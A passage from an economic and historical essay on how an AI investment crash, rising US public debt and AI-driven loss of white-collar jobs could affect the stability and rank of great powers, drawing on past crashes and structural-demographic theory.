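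Ferguson's revenue target of $2.7 trillion may well be too low for an investment of $9 trillion once depreciation is counted. After $900 billion of profit, $1.8 trillion is left for all costs. If the equipment lasts five years on average, depreciation comes to $1.8 trillion a year, leaving nothing for electricity or staff. If it lasts ten years, depreciation takes half of that amount. Companies typically expect AI chips to last five or six years, while buildings and power lines last for decades, so annual depreciation depends on how much of the money is spent on chips.

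Missing the target would not necessarily cause a crisis, though. A company that earns 4 per cent instead of 10 disappoints its shareholders but can still pay its lenders if it has not borrowed too much. If share prices fall a long way, Ferguson predicts only a significant economic shock and potentially a recession.

### From falling shares to recession

By a common rule of thumb, American households eventually cut their annual spending by about three cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose. If they had borne the whole $4 trillion loss of that week in November, and prices had stayed down, they would have spent about $120 billion less a year, which is only about 0.4 per cent of national output. Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's second-in-command, estimated in *The Economist* in October 2025 that a much larger fall, on the scale of the dot-com crash, would cost American households over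 $20 trillion and foreign investors over $15 trillion. She expected the loss of consumer spending alone to take about two percentage points off American growth.

The IMF's scenarios are milder for the world as a whole. In January, its *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) estimated that a moderate fall in AI shares, with somewhat tighter credit, would lower global growth by 0.4 per cent. By October the fund had a harsher scenario, in which AI or its profits disappoint, American investment falls, Asian exports suffer and the dollar weakens. Global growth in 2028 would be up to 1.3 percentage points lower, according to 凤凰网, while posttoday's *IMF เตือนหุ้น AI ร่วงหนัก* (2026) reports a loss of 1.1 per cent of world output that year. The IMF stressed that this scenario was not a forecast.

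The IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.4 per cent in 2027, according to *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026). If growth in 2028 would otherwise have been similar, the crash would reduce it to around 2 per cent, whereas in 2009 the world economy shrank. Some countries would suffer far more than the average, especially those that make the hardware. South Korea's exports, for example, were more than 80 per cent higher in September than a year before.

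Whether a crash stays at this size depends mostly on who owes money to whom. American shares fell by about half between 2000 and 2002, and by slightly more between 2007 and 2009. Output barely shrank after the first crash, but it fell by about 4 per cent after the second, and unemployment reached 10 per cent. In the dot-com crash, most of the losses fell on shareholders, who had less money but no loans to default on. In 2008 they fell on banks that had borrowed heavily. Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor found a similar pattern in 17 countries going back to 1870 in *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), with bubbles doing much more harm when credit had grown quickly at the same time.

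The AI boom was at first structured like the boom of 2000 but has been moving towards the structure of 2008. Vamvakidis and Wu report that in the IMF's latest stress test, banks with 22 per cent of the world's banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators require, compared with 18 per cent a year earlier. The test covers a general downturn rather than an AI crash in particular. Pension funds and insurers also hold more assets that are hard to sell, and many rely on the same few asset managers, so they might all try to sell at once. European investors are exposed partly because American technology companies have been issuing bonds in euros to pay for data centres, a risk the ECB raises in Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026).

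There are good reasons to think the damage would be limited. The largest borrowers are among the most profitable companies in history, and the chief credit officer of the rating agency Moody's notes that they entered the boom with plenty of cash. Even the ECB accepts that hyperscalers' earnings have broadly kept up with expectations. In January the IMF estimated that American shares were overvalued by only about half as much as in the dot-com boom, although that was before most hyperscalers began to spend more cash than they generated. Smaller companies that rent out AI chips are in a weaker position. In November the cost of insuring the debt of one, CoreWeave, reached a record high.

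Central banks could also cut interest rates sharply, as they did in 2001 and 2008, but this time they may find it harder. In October oil cost more than $100 a barrel because of war in the Middle East, and in November the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, was still raising rates to control inflation. A central bank can also stop a panic without cutting interest rates. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Fed offered emergency loans to other banks and raised rates again later that month. The Fed would probably be better at preventing a wave of bank failures than a recession.

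### What earlier crashes did to great powers

Five large crashes since the 1840s give some idea of how often financial ruin leads to political ruin.

| Crash | Great powers that lost a regime or rank soon afterwards | Great powers that kept both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Railway shares, 1845–47 | France, whose monarchy fell in 1848 | Britain |
| Railways and banks, 1873 | The Ottoman Empire, which defaulted in 1875 and lost much of its Balkan territory in 1878 | Britain, Germany, Austria-Hungary and the rising United States |
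| Wall Street, 1929, and the Depression | Germany, which lost its democracy in 1933, and Japan, where government by political parties ended in 1932 | The United States, Britain, France |
| Dot-com and telecom shares, 2000 | None | All |
| Housing and banks, 2008 | None | All |

Of these, the British railway boom of the 1840s is the closest match for AI in scale. Britain put about 7 per cent of its national income into railways in 1847, roughly double the share that Van Nieuwerburgh expects AI to take in America. Railway shares lost about two thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. A banking panic in October 1847 ended after the government let the Bank of England issue more notes than the law allowed. In April 1848 the Chartists, who wanted votes for working men, held a huge meeting in London and dispersed peacefully.

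France had a railway boom and a financial crisis in the same years as Britain, and its king lost his throne in February 1848. Harvests had failed in both countries, making bread expensive. But France allowed only about 240,000 of its roughly 35 million people to vote, and the government had refused to let more people vote. Britain had given the vote to much of the middle class in 1832 and had agreed in 1846 to end its tariffs on imported grain. The crash was a trigger in both countries, but only the French monarchy had too few supporters to survive, and France remained a great power even after it fell.

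In 1873 the United States suffered one of the worst crashes in its history after Jay Cooke & Company, a bank that had financed the Northern Pacific Railway, failed. The political damage was serious. Republicans lost the House of Representatives in 1874, and within three years the federal government had given up protecting Black voters in the South. But American industry kept growing, and by the 1890s it was the largest in the world.

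The Ottoman Empire, which had been taking out new foreign loans to pay the interest on old ones, fared worse. European investors stopped lending after 1873, and the government defaulted in 1875. Ministers deposed the sultan in 1876, and Russia invaded in 1877. This is the best example of a crash that contributed to a great power's loss of rank, and it happened to a state that depended on foreign lenders, had rebellions in its provinces and bordered a stronger enemy.

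The Depression after 1929 had the most serious political results. American lenders withdrew their money from Germany, its largest banks failed in July 1931, and about six million Germans were out of work by early 1932. The Nazi share of the vote rose from under 3 per cent in 1928 to 37 per cent in July 1932. The slump in the United States was about as deep, but Americans replaced their president at an ordinary election. Germany's republic was only eleven years old when the slump began, and many judges, officers and politicians had never accepted it.

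Germany also shows that a country can lose its regime without losing its rank as a great power. Within a few years of the Weimar Republic's fall in 1933, Germany was a much stronger military power than before. Its rank collapsed in 1945, after it had started and lost a world war. A crash in AI investment may therefore be more likely to cause harm by making a great power aggressive than by making it fall apart.

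Much of the harm in the 1930s came from policy after the 1929 crash. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), blamed the Federal Reserve for letting the money supply shrink by about a third. Central bankers learned from this, which is one reason no great power's regime fell after the 2008 crash. China gained on the United States in the following years, but it had been growing faster for decades, so the 2008 crash can explain only part of that gain.

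### How voters respond

A few famous cases could mislead, so it helps to look at many smaller political changes. *Going to Extremes* (2016), by Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch, compares what followed financial crises with what followed ordinary recessions. It uses the results of more than 800 general elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014.

After a financial crisis, the vote for far-right parties rose on average by about 30 per cent of its earlier level, for example from 10 per cent of the vote to 13. Far-left parties made no comparable gain. Governing majorities shrank and parliaments split into more parties, which made it harder to agree on a response. General strikes increased by about a third, violent riots doubled, and demonstrations against the government nearly tripled. Ordinary recessions, even deep ones, had no such effect.

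Funke and his colleagues suggest that voters forgive recessions that seem to be caused by outside events, but blame financial crises on greed and bad policy, and resent bailouts. If so, a government that rescued AI companies would run a particular risk of angering voters, many of whom already dislike data centres for raising their electricity bills.

The study's findings are less alarming because most of the political effects faded within ten years and because it covered only banking crises. A crash like that of 2000, in which shareholders took most of the losses, would not count. An AI crash would probably have to spread to banks before it shifted votes on this scale. The results also come from democracies, so they are little help in predicting how China's government would cope with a crash of its own.

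### What would be left afterwards

Investors in Britain's railways lost fortunes, but the country kept the railways. Similarly, many of the companies that laid fibre-optic cables in the late 1990s went bankrupt, but Croucher notes that demand eventually caught up and the networks did not go to waste. If AI follows this pattern, a crash would let new owners buy data centres cheaply, and the country might be stronger ten years later.

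The comparison with rails and cables is weaker for AI chips, which may be obsolete before demand recovers, whereas a railway line from 1847 could still carry trains in 1900. Buildings, power connections, trained engineers and the models themselves would hold their value better. A long pause in building American AI infrastructure could therefore affect the balance of power even if the United States suffered only a recession. Roche thinks a crash would do less harm in China, where companies have put less capital at risk and share prices are lower. That makes decline relative to China a more realistic danger for the United States than collapse.

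The dollar could be the most important difference from 2008. In that crisis, frightened investors bought dollars and American government bonds, so Washington could borrow cheaply to rescue banks and support the economy. In the IMF's harsh scenario for AI, the dollar weakens instead. By November 2026 the American government was already paying close to 5 per cent to borrow for ten years. A crash would be far more dangerous if investors lost confidence in AI and the government's debt at the same time.

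## Public debt and a shrinking tax base

A heavily indebted government has less money to spare during a crash, a war or a wave of unemployment. AI could ease this problem by speeding up economic growth, or worsen it by shifting income away from wages, which most rich countries tax more heavily than profits.

### From Kennedy's overstretch to Ferguson's Law

*The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), by the British historian Paul Kennedy, is the best-known modern account of how money limits power. A growing economy pays for fleets, bases and promises to allies. Later, other economies grow faster, but the commitments remain, so the state spends a larger share of its income on defending them. It then has less to invest, and its growth slows further. Kennedy called this "imperial overstretch" and thought the United States was at risk of it.

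Instead the Soviet Union, which carried a much heavier military burden, collapsed in 1991, and the United States enjoyed a long boom. The political scientist Samuel Huntington had replied to Kennedy in 1988 that high consumption threatened American strength more than defence spending did. The history of the debt since then mostly supports Huntington. In *Putting US Fiscal Policy on a Sustainable Path*, the economists Dynan and Elmendorf (2025) point to large tax cuts, two deep recessions and the government's response to those recessions to explain why the debt has grown so much faster than forecasters expected in 2007.

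Niall Ferguson argues in *Ferguson's Law* (2025) that a great power that spends more on servicing its debt than on defence risks ceasing to be a great power. The point where the two are equal is called the Ferguson limit. He traces the idea to Adam Ferguson, a Scottish philosopher who warned in 1767 that borrowing hides the cost of war and leaves later generations to pay.

In Ferguson's account, the decline starts with repeated deficits, which push up the interest bill. Ministers avoid missing payments because lenders would sell the government's bonds and demand higher rates. Voters resist cuts to pensions and services, so ministers freeze or cut defence spending. Austerity also divides the country, which makes it harder to agree on costly commitments abroad. The armed forces soon run short of troops and munitions, and over decades they miss whole rounds of modernisation. Rivals become bolder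 as they notice these weaknesses.

Kennedy and Ferguson can disagree about the same budget. A state that spends 10 per cent of its income on defence and 2 per cent on interest should worry Kennedy, but it is well within Ferguson's limit. The Soviet Union had a similar budget, and by the late 1980s it was also losing oil revenue. Ferguson suggests that it had hidden debts in its loss-making state enterprises.

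### Great powers on both sides of the limit

Habsburg Spain borrowed against Castilian taxes and American silver to pay for almost constant war. It defaulted on part of its debt eight times between 1557 and 1662, usually by converting short-term loans from bankers into long-term bonds called *juros*. Each conversion brought relief but added to the permanent interest bill. Payments on the *juros* took 52 per cent of Castile's revenue in 1667 and 87 per cent twenty years later.

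The timing fits Ferguson's Law less well than the totals do. Spain lost Portugal in 1640, recognised Dutch independence in 1648 and gave up territory to France in 1659. Yet by Ferguson's figures, military spending averaged 75 per cent of government spending between 1556 and 1659, so interest cannot have averaged more than a quarter. The highest interest bills seem to have come after the main defeats, and partly because of them. Spain had also crossed Ferguson's limit between 1575 and 1583, and Philip II gained the Portuguese crown during that period.

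France is a better example. By 1780, when it was fighting for the American colonists, debt service took 43 per cent of the crown's spending and the War Department about 25 per cent. By 1788 debt service took more than half. Lenders then refused new loans, the government suspended payments, and Louis XVI summoned the Estates General, the assembly whose meeting began the revolution.

But Britain, which won most of its wars with France, was just as far over the limit. In 1792 debt service took 55 per cent of British spending and the armed forces 37 per cent. Between 1754 and 1789 Britain borrowed at rates about 2.4 percentage points lower than France's, because investors trusted Parliament to raise the taxes that would repay them. It could therefore afford a much larger navy. *In Defense of Public Debt* (2021), by Barry Eichengreen and three colleagues, argues more generally that the ability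 to borrow has helped states survive wars and other emergencies.

Ferguson thinks the closest match for the United States today is Britain between the world wars. In 1933 interest took 5.5 per cent of British national income and defence 2.4 per cent. Ministers had held down defence spending for years by assuming that no major war would come within a decade. Britain rearmed in the late 1930s, but too late to deter Hitler. Interwar Britain is Ferguson's best evidence, because the Treasury openly gave cost as its reason for resisting rearmament. But horror at the last war and a shortage of skilled workers also slowed rearmament. Defence spending exceeded interest again in 1937, partly because Britain borrowed £400 million for weapons, so a state can comply with Ferguson's Law by going further into debt.

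Most of the periods below come from Ferguson's paper, and the last column adds what happened next.

| Great power and period | Interest compared with defence | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain, most of the 18th century | Higher, on one of two estimates | Victory in the Seven Years' War, then the loss of thirteen American colonies |
| France, 1780s | Higher | Revolution, then the conquest of much of Europe |
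| Britain, 1818–54 | Higher in almost every year | Britain was the world's leading power |
| Ottoman Empire, 1872–75 | Up to 2.7 times as high | Default, lost territory, and European creditors in control of important taxes from 1881 |
| Austria-Hungary, 1867–1913 | Higher in most years | Defeat and break-up in 1918 |
| Germany, 1893–1913 | About a tenth as high | Defeat and revolution in 1918 |
| Russia, just before 1914 | Lower | Revolution in 1917 |
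| Britain, 1920–36 | Higher | Failure to deter Germany, then victory alongside stronger allies |
| Britain, 1937–96 | Lower | Loss of almost the whole empire |
| United States, 1920s | Higher | Became a superpower after 1945 |

The historical record is too mixed to support a law. Heavy interest payments preceded the Ottoman and Austro-Hungarian disasters, but also Britain's greatest success and America's rise. Germany and Russia stayed within the limit and fell anyway. Ferguson accepts several of these exceptions. He calls the limit an indicator rather than a guarantee of decline, and notes that a country may cross it simply because it has won a war and sent its soldiers home. He also argues that Britain remained a great power until about 2010, when it crossed the limit again, although most historians think it lost that status decades earlier.

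Ferguson chose his cases partly because they had carried heavy debts for a long time and resembled the modern United States. Such a sample cannot show whether indebted powers fall more often than others. A fair test would cover every great power and compare those above the limit with those below it in each decade.

The paper also defines the limit in two ways. In the abstract, a state crosses it when interest exceeds defence spending, but the introduction also counts repayments of principal. This makes a large difference for a government that borrows short-term. Ma (2026) reports in *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day and jumped 8%* that more than $10 trillion of American debt falls due within twelve months. That is over ten times the defence budget, but Washington will repay nearly all of it with new borrowing, so interest alone is the more sensible measure. Ferguson uses it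 for the United States.

### Where the United States stands

In 2024 American net interest reached 3.1 per cent of GDP and defence spending was 3.0 per cent. Apart from one quarter in 1998, this had not happened since the 1920s. The gap has since widened. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the government paid $1.05 trillion in net interest. Peck (2026), in *The budget deficit swells, while the cost of debt rises*, gives this as 3.3 per cent of GDP, and Ma as 3.2 per cent, but either would be a record. (News reports sometimes quote $1.14 trillion, which leaves out some interest that the government receives.)

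In February, the US Congressional Budget Office's *By the Numbers* (2026) put defence spending at 2.8 per cent of GDP for the year. It forecast that in 2036 defence spending would be 2.4 per cent of GDP and interest payments 4.6 per cent.

The United States crossed the limit mainly because it won the Cold War and spent less on its forces, which are still the most expensive in the world. Between the Cuban missile crisis and the fall of the Berlin Wall, interest averaged 1.8 per cent of GDP and defence 6.4 per cent. Interest has since risen by about 1.5 percentage points, while defence has fallen by more than 3.5. Borrowing another half a per cent of GDP for weapons would bring the country back under the limit but worsen its finances.

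The interest bill is still a problem. In October the government was paying more than 5 per cent to borrow for ten years, compared with the 4.1 per cent that CBO had forecast for 2026. Each extra percentage point on the $10 trillion it must refinance within a year adds $100 billion to annual interest costs. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a group that campaigns for lower deficits, calculates that interest could reach 5.9 per cent of GDP if rates stay about a point above CBO's forecast.

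Long-term interest rates have since come down, partly because AI shares fell, according to Pringle (2026), in *After a summer of reorganizing public debt, the Treasury borrowed more than*. Investors worried about AI companies still saw American government bonds as safe. That offers some reassurance about a future crash, though the fall in shares was brief.

The United States has recovered from a similar position before. Interest took almost as large a share of GDP in 1991, and tax increases and spending cuts under George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton then balanced the budget. Peck sees little willingness in either party to repeat those measures. Ferguson thinks that without radical reform of pensions and health care, only a "productivity miracle" could plausibly bring the country back within the limit, and that AI might provide one.

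### How debt outgrows an economy

Economists usually judge a debt by its ratio to GDP, since a bigger economy can carry a bigger debt. Each year the ratio changes by roughly

(r − g) × debt ratio + primary deficit

where r is the average interest rate on the debt, g is the growth rate of the economy, and the primary deficit is the gap between spending and revenue before interest. Both rates must include inflation or both must leave it out. Dynan and Elmendorf use a slightly more exact version, which divides the first term by 1 + g.

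A hypothetical country has debt of 100 per cent of GDP and a primary deficit of 3 per cent of GDP. Because its real interest rate and real growth rate are both 2 per cent, its debt ratio rises each year by the full primary deficit. AI might raise growth to 4 per cent and the interest rate to 3 per cent, or it might leave both unchanged and reduce labour tax revenue by 2 per cent of GDP.

| | Interest | Growth | Primary deficit | Rise in the first year | Debt after ten years |
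| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 2% | 2% | 3% | 3 points | 130% |
| AI speeds up growth | 3% | 4% | 3% | 2 points | 119% |
| AI reduces labour taxes | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5 points | 150% |
| Both | 3% | 4% | 5% | 4 points | 138% |

Doubling the growth rate slows the rise in the debt ratio, but with the same primary deficit every year, the ratio would keep rising towards 300 per cent. The higher interest rate also raises the interest bill immediately, from 2 to 3 per cent of GDP. A country in an AI boom could therefore have healthier finances than before and still move further past the Ferguson limit.

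### Whether growth would be enough

In September the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that with 3 per cent growth "we grow our way out of this". Suppose the economy does grow at 3 per cent, with 2 per cent inflation, and the government pays 5 per cent on its debt. Interest and growth cancel out again, so the debt ratio rises by the whole primary deficit, which was about 2.9 per cent of GDP in fiscal 2026. For now the United States does better than this because it pays only about 3.5 per cent on average, thanks to bonds it sold when rates were low. It loses that advantage as those bonds mature.

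Interest rates would probably rise in an AI boom, because companies would borrow more to build data centres and people who expected to be richer later would save less now. Dynan and Elmendorf note that in CBO's analysis, faster productivity growth raises the average interest rate by about as much as it raises economic growth. Public finances then benefit only through a smaller primary deficit, as higher incomes bring in more tax.

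That benefit can still be large. CBO estimated in 2024 that an extra half a percentage point of productivity growth each year would leave the debt ratio more than 40 points lower after thirty years. But CBO now expects debt of about 175 per cent of GDP in 2056, so a reduction of that size would leave it at roughly 135 per cent, well above today's 100 per cent. Dynan and Elmendorf expect AI to speed up productivity growth for a long period at some point, but they doubt the effect would last for decades, because the gains from computers and the internet did not.

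The Congressional Budget Office's official forecast assumes AI will raise productivity growth by only 0.1 percentage points, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. That estimate would be far too low if AI came to do most intellectual work.

How much AI-driven growth would reduce deficits depends largely on whether the government spends the extra revenue. Federal spending other than interest is about 20 per cent of GDP. If AI made the economy 10 per cent larger and spending stayed as planned, that share would drop to about 18 per cent, and most of the primary deficit would disappear. But as voters get richer, they usually want better roads, schools and hospitals. Dynan and Elmendorf point out that Congress has regularly raised spending that would otherwise have shrunk relative to the economy, and has cut taxes when revenue would otherwise have grown.

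### Taxing an economy with less work

The most detailed estimate of AI's effect on budgets, *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026), covers the European Union. It models a scenario in which machines take over another 5 per cent of tasks in private firms and 2.5 per cent in public services. Each task initially costs 20 per cent less once automated. In this scenario, the economy grows by 12 per cent and wages rise, but a larger share of income goes to the owners of capital. European governments tax them more lightly than workers, so tax revenue grows more slowly than the economy. If public services expand as much as people want them to, the deficit widens by nearly 1 per cent of value added, a measure close to GDP.

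If governments instead keep public services at their current level, the deficit shrinks by 1.5 per cent. Bastani and colleagues calculate that services could grow by 7.3 per cent without adding to the deficit, less than the 11.3 per cent people would want. A competent government could manage that gap.

But the estimate covers a modest amount of automation and leaves out any rise in unemployment. If foreign investors supply the extra capital, the deficit grows even when public services do not, because profits paid abroad escape the tax on consumption and possibly the tax on capital too. Because the United States and China own most of the leading AI companies, they should lose less revenue than countries that rent AI from them.

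In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider what would happen if machines could do nearly all valuable work. As capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent, the most that any tax on labour can raise approaches zero as a share of output. If wages fell from 60 to 30 per cent of GDP, for example, a 25 per cent tax on them would raise 7.5 per cent of GDP instead of 15.

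Korinek and Lockwood would then rely mainly on taxing consumption, since people who live on dividends still have to spend money. They also consider a later stage, in which AGI systems use most resources for their own expansion and human consumption becomes a small part of the economy. Governments would then have to tax the AGI systems' capital directly. Higher taxes now would leave less capital to grow, just as a larger catch leaves fewer fish to breed. In a simple version of their model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4 per cent a year. Korinek and Lockwood do not forecast when either stage might arrive.

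Each remedy has drawbacks. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that consumption taxes usually fall hardest on the poor. European governments already collect one, value added tax, on most purchases. The American federal government has no such tax and would have to create one or find another source of revenue. Sceptics cited in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argue that a robot tax would be hard to define and administer. Korinek and Lockwood oppose taxing computing power at the first stage because it would discourage investment.

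Some of the lost revenue might return without any new tax. Dynan and Elmendorf observe that the richest 1 per cent of American households pay about 30 per cent of their income in federal tax, while those in the middle pay about 14 per cent. If 6 per cent of all income moved from the middle to the top, federal revenue would rise by about 1 per cent of GDP. Much of that revenue would go on benefits for the people who had lost income. The estimate also depends on AI's gains arriving in a form the government taxes. A founder whose shares double in value, for example, owes no tax on the gain until selling them.

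AI has not yet visibly damaged the American tax base. Receipts from income and payroll taxes rose in fiscal 2026. Weinzierl (2025) points out in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* that governments have rebuilt their tax systems before, adopting the modern income tax in the early twentieth century and value added tax later in the century. Those reforms sometimes came late. If AI moved income from wages to profits within a few years, a slow legislature could run up a great deal of debt before it agreed on how to replace the lost revenue. France was a rich country when its monarchy fell, but ministers had failed for decades to tax its wealth effectively.

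### Four countries to 2050

Ageing reduces the number of taxpayers even without AI. In *Using AI to model future societal instability*, Zeng, Blank and Schroeder of the University of Oxford compared how the United States, Sweden, India and China would cope. They wanted an alternative to the work of Peter Turchin, who predicts political crisis in countries with too many would-be elites. The three researchers expect most countries to face lasting pressure as the cost of pensions and health care outgrows revenue, and politics to shift gradually rather than break down.

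The working-age share of China's population peaked in 2010 and should be about 15 percentage points lower by 2050, a much larger fall than the roughly four points expected in the United States and two in Sweden and India. Zeng and colleagues forecast a "fiscal crisis" for China between 2029 and 2050 and a need for higher taxes in India. They expect Sweden to remain stable. The United States should also remain stable because foreigners want dollars and will lend to it on easy terms, though it may lack the political will to pay for Social Security.

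The method is too simple to support much confidence. The researchers extended three years of data on revenue and spending in a straight line to 2050 and found no large change in any of the four countries. The predicted crisis in China is therefore a judgement based on its population, not a result of the projection. In 2023 they also gave their data to the chatbot Claude and asked it for a forecast. It predicted that China's revenue would fall from 26 to 23 per cent of GDP and its spending from 35 to 31 per cent. That would reduce the deficit slightly, from 9 to 8 per cent of GDP, which does not indicate a crisis.

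The forecast leaves out AI's effect on growth and taxes, which could matter most in China. A country with a shrinking workforce has the most to gain from machines that replace workers, provided it can tax what the machines produce. Ferguson finds it hard to say which side of his limit China is on, because nobody outside the government knows the true size of its local debts or its military budget.

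## Job loss, frustrated graduates and revolt

People who lose their jobs to AI pay less tax, and they may also turn against their government. Structural-demographic theory is the most developed account of when such anger becomes dangerous. Its main theorists, the American sociologist Jack Goldstone and the biologist-turned-historian Peter Turchin, argue that revolts follow when living standards fall, would-be elites outnumber the positions open to them, and the state runs short of money.

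### From crowded kingdoms to crowded professions

In *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991), Goldstone asked why England, the Ottoman Empire and China all fell into crisis in the first half of the seventeenth century, and France in 1789. His explanation begins with population growth. England's population roughly doubled between the early sixteenth century and 1640. Harvests did not keep up, so food prices rose and real wages fell. The crown's rents and customary taxes lagged behind prices, which left Charles I short of money. High food prices enriched many landowners, and the gentry roughly tripled in number, but the court, the Church and the law could not offer three times as many posts. When Charles quarrelled with Parliament, a revolt could draw its leaders from the many frustrated gentlemen and its followers from the many poor.

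Industrial countries can feed a growing population, so Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, looks at the labour market instead. In his model, wages depend on output per head, the balance between the supply of workers and the demand for them, and workers' power. When wages fall behind output, employers keep the difference. More people can then afford to seek elite status, and elite overproduction follows. Turchin calls those who fail and turn against the system "counter-elites". A baby boom lowers wages in the model by adding workers, and AI could also lower them by reducing the demand for workers.

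### The political stress index

Goldstone also proposed an index of the pressure on a state, which Turchin revised:

Political stress = mass discontent × elite competition × state fiscal distress

Each part is itself a product of two or three quantities.

| Part of the index | What goes into it |
| --- | --- |
| Mass discontent | GDP per head divided by the typical wage; the share of people who live in cities; the share aged 20 to 29 |
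| Elite competition | GDP per head divided by average elite income; the number of elites divided by the number of government posts |
| State fiscal distress | Public debt divided by GDP; public distrust of the state |

Cities and age matter because crowds gather more easily in towns and people in their twenties are the easiest to radicalise.

If all three parts start at 1, and elite competition then doubles while the other two rise by 20 per cent, the index becomes 1.2 × 2 × 1.2 = 2.88. Their average would be 1.47. The higher index does not mean that revolt is 2.88 times as likely, and the formula does not specify a level at which revolt begins.

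Turchin multiplies the seven quantities in his index, which assumes that each problem makes the others more dangerous. This is plausible, since angry crowds achieve little without leaders, ambitious leaders need followers, and a government with money can buy off both, but it remains an assumption. Multiplying also makes the index very sensitive. If all seven quantities rise by 10 per cent, the index nearly doubles, and measurement errors compound in the same way. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates agrarian states but does not test the elite part of the theory, because civil war in its model breaks out automatically once warriors fill 85 per cent of the places the land can support.

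Suppose AI raises GDP by 20 per cent while the typical wage and the public debt stay the same. In the formula, mass discontent then rises by 20 per cent because wages have fallen behind, but debt falls by a sixth relative to GDP, and the two changes cancel out exactly. If nothing else changes, political stress depends on whether elite incomes keep up with the economy.

### Turchin's warning about lawyers

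In *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*, written soon after ChatGPT appeared, Turchin argues that the danger of a new technology depends on how much power those it harms have. Between 1900 and 1960, cars and tractors reduced the number of horses in the United States from 21 million to 3 million, but horses had no power to resist. Real wages for American men without degrees have stagnated since the late 1970s. These men had votes but few leaders, so they backed populists such as Donald Trump.

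AI also threatens the jobs of people with advanced degrees, who have the skills and connections to organise. Turchin worries most about young lawyers. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. Starting salaries have split into two groups, with about a quarter of new graduates earning around $190,000 and about half around $60,000, often with student debts of $160,000 or more. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate 44 per cent of legal work. Turchin expects about a decade of severe instability, driven by ambitious people with large student debts and nothing to lose.

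The argument about lawyers is weaker than the argument about graduates in general. Turchin points out that Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained in law, but he also lists Lincoln and Gandhi, and lawyers are common in politics of every kind. Israel has more lawyers per head than the United States and has had no revolution. American law schools have also shrunk since their peak in 2013, and about 93 per cent of the class of 2024 had jobs within ten months, the highest share on record. Generative AI had not kept new graduates out of the profession by then, though it has improved a great deal since.

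### What has happened to jobs so far

The best evidence of harm to young workers comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP's records on millions of American workers up to June 2026 to compare jobs that AI can largely do, such as programming, with jobs it cannot. It found no sign of widespread job losses. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

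The 19 per cent figure is relative to employment in the less exposed jobs. If employment in those jobs had grown by 10 per cent, for example, employment in the exposed jobs would have fallen by about 11 per cent.

Higher interest rates are the most obvious rival explanation, because they made technology companies cut back just as ChatGPT arrived. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same three economists reply that interest rates affect employment overall but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), where they work, reports that the pattern remains after accounting for interest rates and remote work, and after excluding the technology industry. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger used different data to compare firms that had adopted AI with firms that had not, and found a similar drop in junior jobs.

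A November report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued along its 2005–19 path (summarised in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers have mostly stopped hiring rather than laid people off.

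The researchers at Burning Glass accept that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree may explain part of the gap, and the timing supports this. According to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), employment in the core white-collar industries peaked in November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month, so AI can hardly have started the decline. But output in those industries kept growing as employment shrank, which would be surprising if demand for their work had simply fallen.

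Other studies found almost no effect on the labour market. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), matched a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. They ruled out average effects larger than about 2 per cent on either. The Budget Lab at Yale found in 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread. Both studies cover a period when most people used AI to answer questions or draft text, so they are a poor guide to the effects of agents that complete whole tasks.

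Young graduates rely heavily on professional and managerial work. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of American graduates aged 22 to 27 are in professional, managerial, business or financial jobs, compared with 17 per cent of people the same age without degrees. If AI shuts out newcomers while established professionals keep their posts, it produces the frustrated graduates Turchin worries about.

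So far, the effect is much smaller than the doubling of elite competition in the example above. If white-collar jobs stand in for elite positions, a shortfall of 1.5 million raises the number of candidates per position by about 5 per cent. Elite competition would double only if half the positions disappeared.

Future losses may also fall mainly on people Turchin would not count as elite. *Workforce in motion*, a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need to find new kinds of work over the next decade. More than 70 per cent of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid two fifths of jobs, such as office support and retail. According to the forecast, the economy could create more jobs than it loses, but only one worker in seven could make the move with little or no retraining.

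### A scenario of mass layoffs

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published in February 2026 by the investment-research firm Citrini Research, describes a much worse outcome. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and share prices have fallen by 38 per cent. The firm calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

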